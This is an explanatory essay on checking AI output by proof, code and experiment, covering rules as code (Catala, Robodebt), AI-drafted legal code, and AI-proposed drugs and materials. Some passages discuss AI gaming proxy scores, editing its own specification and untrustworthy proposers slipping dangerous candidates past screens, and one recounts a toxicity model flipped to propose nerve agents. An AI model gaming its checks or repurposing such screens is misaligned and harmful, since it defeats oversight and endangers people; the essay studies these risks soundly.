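This calculation assumes that gusts are independent, but real gusts tend to come in clusters, and a storm could break the assumption for an hour at a time. Other errors are permanent. If the designers have the wrong figure for the craft's mass, for example, the model is wrong at every step. A 0.1 percent chance of such a mistake doesn't grow with time, but calm weather doesn't reduce it either.

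Dickson also argues that guarantees will hold only for short periods. Ammann answers that short periods can be enough, because a black-box simplex design needs to check only a couple of steps ahead before checking again. Frequent checks keep errors in the predicted position from building up, but they all use the same model, so if the model underestimates the wind, that error will affect every check.

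A runtime monitor can detect this kind of error. The craft's monitor can calculate the wind at each step by subtracting half the old position from the new one. If a steady wind of 0.3 metres begins, the monitor detects it on the first step. The craft drifts no more than 0.6 metres from the centre, which leaves time to switch to a stronger controller. But a sudden push of 0.6 metres when the craft is at the edge carries it out in the same second, before any monitor can respond.

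## Laws and benefit rules drafted as code

Writing a law or regulation in a form that a computer can execute is known as rules as code. Many tax and benefit laws are good candidates for the verifiable-artifact pattern because they consist largely of definitions and arithmetic. But a program that calculates taxes or benefits depends on how well somebody has read the law, just as a proof about a controller depends on how well its equations describe the machine.

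### Deciding a claim or drafting the rule

An AI could read a family's application for a child benefit and the law, then decide the claim itself. An official checking its work would have to go through the claims one by one, and two families in the same position might get different answers.

*TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this by giving leading models all the information needed for simplified US federal tax returns. The models got fewer than a third of the returns right. They misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, but a higher success rate doesn't make each decision easier to check.

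The AI could instead write a program that applies the rule. Officials and lawyers would compare the program with the statute, test it, and then run it on every claim. The program gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, and a family whose claim is denied can find out which paragraph of the law led to the denial.

An AI that decides claims one at a time makes scattered mistakes, whereas a faulty program makes the same mistake for everyone in the same position. The program's mistake is easier to trace and fix, but it can harm many people before anyone notices.

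### From nationality law to family benefits

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) translates much of the 1981 act into a form of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Under the act's first clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act came into force is a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, their father or mother was a citizen or was settled in the country. The Prolog version of this clause has almost the same structure as the English one.

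The team repeatedly had to revise earlier work when it reached later clauses. Under one section, a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and under another, children can become legitimate if their parents marry later. The team therefore had to replace "is a parent of" with "is a parent of on this date" in every rule that used it.

Some choices went beyond translating the act. The act treats an abandoned newborn as if born in the country to a qualifying parent, which suggests citizenship from birth. But nobody knows exactly when an abandoned baby was born, so the program grants citizenship from the day somebody found the baby. Sergot and colleagues call this an approximation and say it would be easy to change.

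The program leaves vague conditions for people to judge. The act refers to "good character", for example, so the program can answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. At a demonstration in 1984, officials who had worked on the act pointed out that such a program could also help people draft laws by showing them a rule's consequences before it took effect.

Mohun and Roberts (2020) made a broader proposal for the OECD in *Cracking the code*. Normally lawyers draft a rule, and then every agency and company that has to apply it translates it into its own software. Mohun and Roberts suggest that governments instead write one official version in code together with the text, and publish both. They knew of no government doing this on a large scale, and they left open what legal status the code should have and how anyone would find and correct errors in it.

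Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) introduced Catala, a programming language for writing laws as code. The programmer copies a paragraph of the law into the file and writes the code for it directly underneath, so a lawyer can compare the two.

Statutes usually state a general rule first and the exceptions later. In US tax law, for example, people who sell their home can exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their income, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples. In most programming languages, a programmer would tend to write both cases in one place. In Catala, the code under the later paragraph can declare an exception to the earlier definition. The program stops with an error if two definitions apply to the same case and neither is an exception to the other, or if it needs a value that nobody has defined.

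Using Catala, Merigoux and colleagues wrote the whole calculation of French family benefits as set out in 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. The result is about 1,500 lines long, including the legal text. They compared it with the French government's online simulator on a set of test cases and found no differences.

But the simulator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so the team then read its source code. They found that it had missed an exemption from the income cap on these benefits for families with one child in France's overseas territories. The test cases hadn't exposed the error, presumably because none described such a family. The simulator's developers corrected it after the team reported it.

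### A rule with an exception and a threshold

*CUTECat* (2024), which describes a tool for testing Catala programs, includes a tax rule short enough to work through by hand. Under this rule, everyone pays 20 percent of their income in tax, but those with incomes of $10,000 or less pay 10 percent, and those with three or more children pay 15 percent.

A programmer would make 20 percent the general rule and the other two rates exceptions. Both exceptions apply to a parent with three children and an income of $8,000, and the rule gives neither priority, so the program stops.

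If the rate for large families takes precedence, the parent pays $1,200, which is $400 more than a childless person with the same income, but if the rate for low incomes does, the parent pays $800. Most people would guess that the lawmakers meant the second, but that isn't written in the text, and the program can't run until somebody decides.

The rule has another problem at the income threshold. A childless person who earns $10,000 pays $1,000 and keeps $9,000. Someone who earns one dollar more pays $2,000.20 and keeps $8,000.80, so the extra dollar costs them $999.20. They would have to earn $11,250 to be as well off as before. Benefits that stop abruptly at an income limit create the same kind of cliff. To look for cliffs, a checker can test whether people with the same number of children always keep at least as much when they earn more. For any two incomes *x* and *y*:

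$$y > x \;\Longrightarrow\; y - \text{tax}(y) \,\ge\, x - \text{tax}(x)$$

A solver would quickly find the counterexample of $10,000 and $10,001. The rule itself has this cliff, so the counterexample doesn't mean that the program is wrong, and a programmer who smoothed the cliff out would be misapplying the law. Only the legislature can remove it. French family benefits, for example, have special rules for households just above an income threshold.

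### What a machine can check and what it can't

CUTECat looks for troublesome cases automatically, using a method called concolic execution. It runs the program on one household and records the conditions that led to the result. It then uses a solver to find a household for which one of those conditions would come out differently, runs the program on that household, and repeats the process. This can reach combinations that no official thought to test, such as a low income together with three children.

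A machine can make at least four useful checks on the tax rule:

| Check | What the machine looks for | Result for the tax rule |
|---|---|---|
| No gaps | A household that gets no answer | None, because 20 percent applies by default |
| No contradictions | A household to which two conflicting rules apply | An income of $8,000 and three children |
| Agreement with official examples | A worked case with a different result | Depends on which examples officials supply |
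| No cliffs | A household that keeps less after earning more | Incomes of $10,000 and $10,001 |

None of these checks can establish that the program encodes the law correctly. If the statute taxes income after deductions but the programmer uses income before deductions, the program would still return a result for everyone, and the solver would find the same contradiction and cliff. An official example could expose the mistake, but only if it involved someone with deductions.

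People therefore have to compare the code with the law, and they can miss errors. Merigoux and colleagues showed a Catala program to 18 law students who had never programmed, after planting a bug that reversed a comparison. After 15 minutes of questions and answers, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law specified, but only two of them had spotted the bug.

Merigoux and colleagues found this very encouraging, given that the students had only a two-hour introduction. They note that the students were French and the law was American, so specialists would probably do better. But five of the students would have approved a program that did the opposite of what the law says if they had been the final check.

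### How well AI drafts legal code

The Digital Benefits Network and the Massive Data Institute, both at Georgetown University, tested AI on US benefit rules between June 2024 and February 2025. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes the experiments. In one, researchers wrote a template of the rules for SNAP, a food assistance programme, and asked GPT-4o to fill in values such as income limits for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas.

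Without the states' policy manuals, the model got every income and asset limit wrong but did much better on rules that are the same in every state. With passages from the manuals, it filled in everything correctly except one category in each state. The error in Georgia occurred because the document collection lacked the relevant passage and the model answered anyway.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o wrote a program to decide whether SNAP applicants in Georgia have to register for work. The researchers gave it the right excerpt from the manual and tried three approaches. A simple prompt produced unstable code with incorrect results. A detailed prompt produced code that ran better and was partly correct. In the third approach, the model wrote a summary, then an outline of the logic, then the program, which didn't run. According to the summary on Digital Government Hub, automatic checks or experts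 have to catch errors at each step before the next one. The experiment covered only one rule in one state, the researchers gave qualitative ratings instead of scores, and GPT-4o is now far behind the best models.

The benefit of a template was also one of the lessons from a contest between twelve teams, according to the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network Showcases Twelve Generative AI Experiments for Benefits Policy*. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) likewise has models write Python code inside a structure that people built by hand. A template makes the task easier because people have already decided which facts matter.

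Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, tested models on writing Catala. They collected 591 French legal provisions that people had already translated and kept 89 for the test. Each model received the text of a provision and the human-written declarations of its variables.

GPT-4.1 wrote valid Catala for 2 percent of the provisions when given no examples, 46 percent when given one and 89 percent when given 16. Two open-weight models that the team trained on the other provisions reached 93 percent.

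Valid code can still encode a rule incorrectly, however. The team's other measures compare each draft with the human version, which is a poor guide to whether the draft works. One draft lost marks for ending a rule "on or before 30 April" instead of "before 1 May", which means the same thing. Another made a more serious error by leaving out an exception that the provision introduced with "except in the case of". A third had the right amounts and start date but an invented end date, because the provision didn't give one. Lorenzo and colleagues didn't run the drafts on test households, so nobody knows how many would have calculated the right amount. They don't recommend using the code without edits, but think it could save time for the lawyers and programmers who now write Catala together.

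Once a law is correctly translated into code, a computer can easily apply it. SARA, a set of US tax provisions and cases, comes with hand-written translations into Prolog. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025) reports that a program using these translations solves every case, while language models struggle to answer the questions directly. The paper therefore uses a model for the translation and a solver for the reasoning.

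*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that a language model translate statutes, regulations and court decisions into an extended version of Catala that can also express duties and time. It treats the translation as unreliable and adds a small trusted kernel that doesn't depend on the model. Such a kernel can check that a conclusion follows from the encoded rules, but it can't check whether those rules match the statute. The paper also proposes using the verified law to train legal AI, which could then learn any misreading in the code.

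*Machina Pauliana* (2026) uses a hand-written Catala program for a Dutch rule that can undo transactions that harmed creditors before a bankruptcy. The language model supplies only the inputs that depend on open-textured terms, which it judges by looking up similar past cases. The model therefore doesn't translate the rule into code, but it is involved in every decision. Officials can check the program once, but they would have to check the model's judgments case by case.

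A small study from August shows how hard it is to review legal code. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the author asked a January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 to turn four legal statements into formal logic. The author had developed the notation with the model in the same session, but still missed three of its failures until preparing the paper. The test is too small and the model too old to show much about how often AI gets the law wrong today, but the lapse was in the author's review, and a better model wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

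### People who encode the same law differently

Reviewers also need some idea of what the right code would look like, and experts may disagree about that. In late 2020, Australian researchers asked three legally trained assistants to encode the same parts of the country's Copyright Act in a logic that can express duties, permissions and exceptions. The three had already worked together on a project to turn legislation into code.

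In the first week the assistants worked separately on four exceptions that let people use copyrighted work for purposes such as research or parody. On average, only 4 percent of the terms they defined matched, and none of their rules did. Before starting on different sections in the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on the main terms. The share of matching terms rose to 58 percent, but only 1 percent of the rules matched.

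These figures overstate the disagreement, because the comparison counted differences in wording as well as in meaning. One person might write "if A or B, then C" as one rule and another as two. After the researchers tidied up the names and structure of the rules, the matching share rose to 17 percent for the first week and 39 percent for the second. Some of the remaining differences came from features of the law, such as vague terms, ambiguous sentences and overlaps between sections. With three participants and different sections each week, the experiment can't show how much the meeting helped.

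Running the three versions on the same cases would measure disagreement better, because programs that look very different can give identical results and a one-symbol difference can change the results for thousands of people. AI makes this test much easier, since several models can each draft the rule and a solver can search for a claimant who gets different results under different drafts. Lawyers would then only have to decide real disagreements, such as the tax on the parent with three children. Like TiCoder's questions to programmers, this test misses any misreading that all the drafts share.

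People are also trying to make encoding more systematic. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, set out a step-by-step method for turning a fragment of legal text into rules, and tested it in an experiment. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, report that researchers increasingly question literal translation and look for methods closer to how lawyers interpret statutes. A shared method can make encoders agree on an interpretation that a court may still reject.

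### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, software consistently applied a rule that the law didn't contain. In the second half of the 2010s, the agency that pays welfare benefits used automated data matching to look for people it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread that income evenly across the fortnights.

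Suppose a benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100 in a fortnight. Someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Their income for the year is $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight. The averaging rule applies that $500 to every fortnight, so it calculates an overpayment of $200 for each fortnight on the benefit and a total debt of $2,600, although they owe nothing.

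This rule has no gaps or contradictions, and it gives the right answer for anyone whose earnings are steady. A single worked example with uneven earnings would have exposed the problem, but the government would still have had to act on the result. A later public inquiry found that government lawyers had warned before the launch that the plan didn't fit the law. The scheme raised hundreds of thousands of false debts and led to a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

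No AI wrote the averaging rule, and people could have checked it at any time. Publishing the code next to the statute would have let the recipients' lawyers see that no paragraph of the law allowed averaging. When the Georgetown researchers published their report in 2025, no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source.

### An aid, an official reading or the law itself

The most cautious view is that code should only help people apply the law. In Australia, for instance, courts have the final say on what a statute means, so even a government department's encoded version is only one reading of it. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns against reducing legal rules to technical instructions for compliance. People can argue about what a text means, which gives them some protection that a program's output doesn't.

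Mohun and Roberts want governments to go further and issue an official version. Companies and agencies would no longer have to make their own translations, and people would know which program the government endorses. An official version doesn't have to bind the courts. A government could promise, for example, never to reclaim money it paid because of a mistake in its code, and still let claimants argue that the statute entitles them to more.

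Making the code the law would remove the gap between text and program, but it would make every bug legally binding. If the French simulator's code had been the law, single-child families overseas would have had no exemption and no text to appeal to. The parent with three children and an income of $8,000 would have no tax rate. Legislators would also vote on programs that most of them couldn't read.

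Software without legal authority can still have a lot of power in practice. Sarah Lawsky, the law professor whose work led to Catala, points out in Communications of the ACM that tax forms, which turn tax law into a procedure, are not a direct translation of the statute, but most people still follow them. The Robodebt software had no authority to change the law either, but it determined how much hundreds of thousands of people were told they owed until the courts became involved.

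For rules that are mostly arithmetic, an official version that courts can overrule seems the best of the three. If a court finds that the program has misread the statute, the agency can correct the program, run it again on past claims, and pay everyone the mistake affected, including people who never appealed. If officials or an AI had decided those claims one at a time, the agency would have to reopen each of them.

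## Hypotheses, predictions and designs checked by experiment

Proofs about controllers need equations that describe the machine, and much of science has no equations that accurate. Nobody can reliably calculate whether a new drug will help patients, or what will form when a furnace heats three powders together. An AI can still deliver something checkable in these fields, but people have to check it by experiment.

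Here the artifact is a testable claim or design, together with a statement of what result would count as failure. "Drug A may help people with a certain eye disease" is too vague to test. A testable version specifies the cells, the dose, the measurement and the threshold. For example, cells given the drug will clear at least twice as much debris as control cells given only the solvent, and if they don't, the claim has failed. Without the control cells, nobody could tell the drug's effect from the effects of the solvent or the handling.

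### What a positive result is worth

Unlike a sound proof checker, an experiment can accept a wrong answer, because cells vary, instruments drift, and some patients get better on their own. Statisticians describe a test by its false-positive rate, which is the chance that a false claim passes, and its power, which is the chance that a true claim passes. Researchers commonly aim for a false-positive rate of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent.

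Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 drugs and 100 of them work. The test passes about 80 of those 100 and about 45 (5 percent) of the 900 that don't work. So about 125 drugs pass, and about 80 of them, or 64 percent, work.

Now suppose only 10 of the 1,000 work. The test passes 8 of them and about 50 useless ones, so only about 14 percent of the drugs that pass are any good. The test is the same in both cases. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of proposals that were true before anyone tested them. If *b* is the base rate, *w* the power and *a* the false-positive rate, then

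$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{b\,w}{b\,w + (1-b)\,a}$$

In the second example, 86 percent of positive results are wrong. People often assume that a 5 percent false-positive rate means that only 5 percent of them are.

Repeating the test helps a great deal. This table gives the share of surviving proposals that are true after one, two and three passes:

| Base rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
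|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 80% |

Requiring three passes is demanding, since about half of the true proposals will fail at least one test. The figures also assume that the tests' errors are independent. Many laboratory tests measure how brightly cells glow, and a drug that glows itself could pass such a test every time it is repeated. A different kind of measurement, preferably in another laboratory, would catch this.

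### When the AI proposes thousands of candidates

The number of failed attempts doesn't matter once Lean accepts a proof, but it matters a lot for an experiment. If an AI proposes 10,000 useless drugs, about 500 will pass a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate, and a report that describes only the best of them could look very impressive. A long list of candidates probably also contains a smaller share that work than a short one, because the AI's later ideas are likely to be worse than its first.

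One remedy is to make the test stricter in proportion to the number of candidates. With 10,000 candidates, a false-positive rate of 0.05 / 10,000 per test, or 5 in a million, keeps the chance of any false pass at 5 percent or less. But true candidates then fail more often unless the experiments are larger.

The same problem arises within a single experiment if the analyst can decide afterwards what counts as success. If a drug does nothing and researchers measure 14 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is statistically significant at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. A person might stop after a few analyses out of fatigue or embarrassment, but an AI can try thousands in an afternoon.

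This is why the criterion, including the main outcome, the threshold, the number of samples and the method of analysis, has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Somebody other than the AI should hold the record of it, under the same rule that stops an agent from editing its own specification. The record should also list every candidate tested, because the base-rate calculation needs the number of candidates.

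### Structures that nobody has published yet

Protein research has had a well-designed check of this kind since 1994. A protein is a chain of small units called residues that folds into a particular shape. Predicting that shape from the sequence of residues was an open problem for decades. Every two years, an event called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) tests how well people can predict it.

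Laboratories that have worked out a protein's structure but not yet published it tell the CASP organizers. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes how the organizers release only the sequences, competing groups submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. *Blind Evaluation of Hybrid Protein Structure Analysis Methods based on Cross-Linking* reports that the assessors don't know whose prediction they are scoring.

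One of the main scores, the GDT, counts how many residues the prediction puts in nearly the right place. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* gives the formula, in which *P*ₙ is the percentage of residues within *n* ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre):

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

A prediction with 60 percent of its residues within 1 ångström, 80 percent within 2, 90 percent within 4 and 95 percent within 8 scores about 81.

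A detailed prediction of this sort is very unlikely to be right by luck, so the base rate matters much less. If a wrong prediction passed only once in a million tries, more than 99.9 percent of the predictions that passed would be correct, even with a base rate of 1 percent. An AI that delivers a detailed prediction is therefore easier to check than one that says a drug "may help".

The field regards the performance of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 at the fourteenth CASP, in 2020, as a breakthrough. In the next round, no group stood out, and most of the top scorers used AlphaFold2 in some way (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023, *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*).

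Checking the protein structure predictions in CASP15 took a lot of laboratory work. According to *Protein target highlights in CASP15*, 48 research groups in 14 countries supplied the experimental structures. The organizers released 98 targets and had to cancel five because the experimental structures weren't ready in time.

CASP checks methods, so a user who applies one to a new protein relies on the method's record. Like software that passes all its tests, a method that got all 93 remaining targets right could still fail on about 3 in 93, or 3 percent, of similar proteins, an estimate statisticians call the rule of three. The record is even weaker evidence for proteins whose structures no laboratory can determine, because they never become targets.

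### An eye drug proposed by software

In most research, unlike in CASP, nobody knows whether an answer exists, and the AI has to propose something that may be false. Robin, a system of several AI agents built by the San Francisco laboratory FutureHouse, reads papers, proposes experiments and analyses the results. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

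Robin read 151 papers, then proposed and ranked ten mechanisms behind the disease. It chose to focus on the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that swallow debris from the neighboring light-sensing cells. In patients, they do this less well. Robin then read about 400 more papers and proposed 30 candidates that might make these cells swallow more. An AI judge ranked the candidates in a tournament, and the researchers tested the top five.

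The researchers left the cells with each drug for an hour, then added tiny beads that light up once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the light three hours later. Cells with only the solvent, DMSO, served as controls. Robin had suggested using real fragments of light-sensing cells, but beads were easier to get.

One of the five, Y-27632, worked. It blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase. Robin then proposed ten more drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, which blocks the same enzyme and which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

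If all 15 drugs had been useless, the chance of at least one false pass at the 5 percent level would have been about 54 percent. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) puts the first round at ten drugs, which would make it about 40 percent. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because two drugs that block the same enzyme both passed, and an earlier laboratory study had already found that Y-27632 restores swallowing in these cells. That study also gave reason to expect a pass, which makes the discovery somewhat less surprising.

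The size of the effect is much less certain. Robin's analysis agent found that ripasudil increased swallowing 7.5-fold compared with the controls, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. The instrument measures cells one at a time, and the analyst has to decide which readings come from single, living cells, so different choices give different results. If the criterion had been "at least doubles swallowing", ripasudil would have met it only in the AI's analysis.

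Robin normally guards against this by running the analysis up to ten times and looking for a consensus, but ten runs of the same agent can share a bias. Ghareeb and colleagues say the agent depends heavily on prompts written by experts in the field.

*Nature* published the work in May 2026. By then the team had also tested its findings in cells from human donors, and Robin had proposed a second drug, KL001, which nobody has used in people. In the same issue, a team at Google DeepMind described Co-Scientist, whose suggested leukaemia treatments looked promising in cell lines. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the press release for both papers, notes that the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

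### From cells to 71 patients

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has got further than either. The disease progressively scars the lungs, and no existing treatment reverses it. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule that blocks it.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial to test the drug's effect on patients. The researchers randomly assigned 71 people to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which treatment. Patients also stayed on their usual medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

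The main outcome was safety, measured as the share of patients with at least one adverse event of any kind:

| Group | Patients | With an adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 12 (71%) |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 13 (72%) |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 15 (83%) |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 15 (83%) |

Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The trial was too small to provide much information about rare harms. Even if none of the 54 people on the drug had a particular serious side effect, by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 54, or one in 18.

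A secondary result got the attention. After 12 weeks, patients on 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 186). Patients on the placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres, with an interval from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76.

The drug group therefore did better by about 119 millilitres. Each average is uncertain, though, so the difference is more uncertain than either. Its margin of error is roughly the square root of the two squared margins added together:

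$$\sqrt{87.5^2 + 95.9^2} \approx 130$$

The estimated benefit ranges from about −11 to 249 millilitres, which just includes no benefit. Lung capacity was also one of several secondary outcomes, and the highlighted figure comes from one of three dosing schedules. The result is encouraging, but results like this often shrink in larger trials.

A larger trial would need about 43 patients in each group to have 80 percent power if the true benefit is 119 millilitres, and about 170 if it is half that. Xu and colleagues call for larger and longer trials. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose in a phase 3 trial, which the company describes as the first for a drug made with generative AI.

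### A robot that graded its own work

In Robin's case, people ran the experiments. At the A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots ran the experiments and software decided whether each one had worked. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

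The targets came from databases of compounds that physics calculations predict to be stable. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each one. Robotic arms mixed the powders, heated them, ground the result and put it in an X-ray machine. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, which gives a pattern of peaks. Software compared this pattern with the one expected for the target. If the target made up less than half the sample, another algorithm chose a new recipe.

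Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected publicly soon after the paper appeared. Palgrave and colleagues then reviewed all 43 claimed products (the 41, plus two that had needed human help) in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu et al., 2024) and concluded that none was new.

The critics' main complaint is that the A-Lab's predicted compounds ignore disorder. For example, table salt and potassium chloride can form one crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms share the same positions at random. The calculations behind the databases can't easily handle this, so they assign every atom a definite position and predict an ordered crystal. When the A-Lab tried to make one of these ordered compounds, it often got the disordered version, which chemists probably already knew in about two-thirds of cases.

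X-ray diffraction can often distinguish an ordered structure from a disordered one, because ordering adds extra peaks. But if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, those peaks may be too faint to see. Leeman and colleagues also criticize the software for checking only whether the target could explain the pattern. It should also have checked whether known materials could explain it equally well, since only that check could have shown a claim of novelty to be false.

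Palgrave called the automated analysis "completely novice human level" in Chemistry World (2024). Gerbrand Ceder, one of the laboratory's leaders, had already replied in December 2023 with additional data. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded formally in *Author Correction* (January 2026), saying they meant the materials were new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 claimed successes out of 57. They then re-analysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The re-analysis confirmed 36 successes and left four inconclusive, because other known materials could produce a similar pattern.

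The two sides now agree that the experiment didn't establish 41 new materials. They still count differently, because the corrected paper treats a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material. The corrected figure of 36 successes out of 57 targets is good evidence that a robot can find recipes for materials a computer proposes, but it isn't evidence about discovery.

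By its makers' own count, the checking software was wrong or overconfident in 4 of 40 cases. The larger mistake was to treat anything absent from the database as new, which more careful measurement would not have fixed. The argument over the robot's 17 days of work lasted nearly 26 months, and it was possible only because outsiders could repeat the analysis.

### How often predicted materials form

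In November 2026, a University of Florida group published a test with a stricter definition of success. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) counts a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure forms and nobody has reported the compound before. The group picked 34 three-element compounds from three large databases, melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, and examined the results with X-rays.

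| What formed | Compounds |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure | 6 |
| The right composition in a different ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| A jumble of other compounds | 11 |
| Something they couldn't identify, but not the prediction | 4 |

Of the six compounds in the first row, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si were clearly new. Two others were already known. Di Gianluca and colleagues had screened out reported compounds mainly through the databases, and found the older papers on these two only in a more thorough search afterwards. The sixth, YAl₃Cu₂, is a new composition of a structure already known for the same three elements.

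Three out of 34 is about 9 percent, so the base rate of 10 percent in the first example is realistic here. It varies enormously with how people choose the candidates. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one earlier team that made 15 of its 16 predicted compounds, all from a single chemical family that chemists understand well. Another team tried 15 sulfides and selenides and made none. (The rule of three applies to successes too, and none in 15 is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 20 percent.)

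A published model that estimates from a compound's formula alone how likely its atoms are to mix might have served as a simple filter. Its estimate was 20 percent or less in all six cases where the predicted structure formed, and above 50 percent for nine of the ten disordered versions in the table. This pattern was found by looking back over 34 results, so it needs testing on new ones. The same data do contain a small test. The team had picked eight of the 34 targets partly because the model predicted they would be ordered, and none of the eight ended up in either disordered row, though three still broke down into other compounds.

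A claim that something has a certain property is often easier to settle than a claim that it is new. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a system of four robotic modules that made 3,648 batches of tiny light-emitting crystals, looking for bright ones with a pure colour at six chosen wavelengths. Anyone with the right instrument can measure brightness and colour, and the result is useful even if someone has made the crystal before.

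### Seconds, weeks and years

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, can propose and test ideas quickly because it needs no laboratory. A language model rewrites a program, an automatic evaluator scores the result, and the best versions go back to the model as starting points. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49. A computer can confirm such a method exactly, almost at once. Scoring takes longer for other problems, sometimes hours, but the system can still try a very large number of ideas.

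If scoring a candidate takes one second, an AI's list of 10,000 takes less than three hours. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, so 10,000 recipes would take it about 16 months. The Florida group heated several of its samples for a week each to get a clear answer. Running 10,000 trials the size of rentosertib's would require 710,000 patients.

Rentosertib took about 18 months to go from the choice of target to a candidate molecule, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. It then went through a safety trial with 78 healthy volunteers and the trial with 71 patients, and is now in phase 3. AI has shortened the first stage much more than the trials. A drug meant to slow a disease over years still takes a long time to test.

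The usual answer is to run the checks that need the least time and money first. For example, if 1 percent of 10,000 candidates work, a computed score that passes 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the rest leaves 80 good candidates and 990 bad ones. A laboratory test with the usual 80 percent power and 5 percent false-positive rate then passes 64 good and about 50 bad, so 56 percent of the final list works. Testing all 10,000 in the laboratory would have given 14 percent and taken more than nine times as many experiments. However, screening first loses 36 of the 100 good candidates, compared with 20 if all are tested in the laboratory.

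This works only if the easily computed score tracks what people care about. Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between the calculated stability of the A-Lab's target compounds and whether the robot managed to make them, though all the targets had scored well, which may have hidden a link. An AI that searches hard for high scores will also find candidates that score well because of errors in the scoring, much like a system that learns to satisfy a proxy for harm, and these will look like the best candidates when they reach the laboratory.

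### Screening before the test

A proof checker can reject a dangerous program without running it. A laboratory has to make a design before it can test it, so the experiment is itself an action and carries risks. For example, nobody can find out by experiment whether a new virus spreads easily without having the virus.

A check for danger has to come before the check for quality, and it has to use only the design. The A-Lab followed a mild version of this rule. Its robots handle powders in open air, so the team considered only targets that calculations predicted wouldn't react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water. Drug developers test in stages, from cells and animals to a few healthy volunteers to patients, and each stage limits the damage the next can do.

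No screen is perfect, and more dangerous candidates get through as the number screened grows. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is dangerous and the screen misses 1 percent of the dangerous ones. With 10,000 candidates, there are 10 dangerous ones, and the chance that any gets through is about 10 percent. With a million candidates, about 10 dangerous ones get through. If the AI that proposes the candidates is untrustworthy, the misses won't be random.

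A program that can recognize a poison from its formula can also help someone look for one, so the people who run such a screen have to guard it. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small drug company described an experiment with their own software, which normally marked down molecules that it predicted to be toxic. When they set it to favour toxicity instead, it produced 40,000 candidates in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They didn't make any of them.

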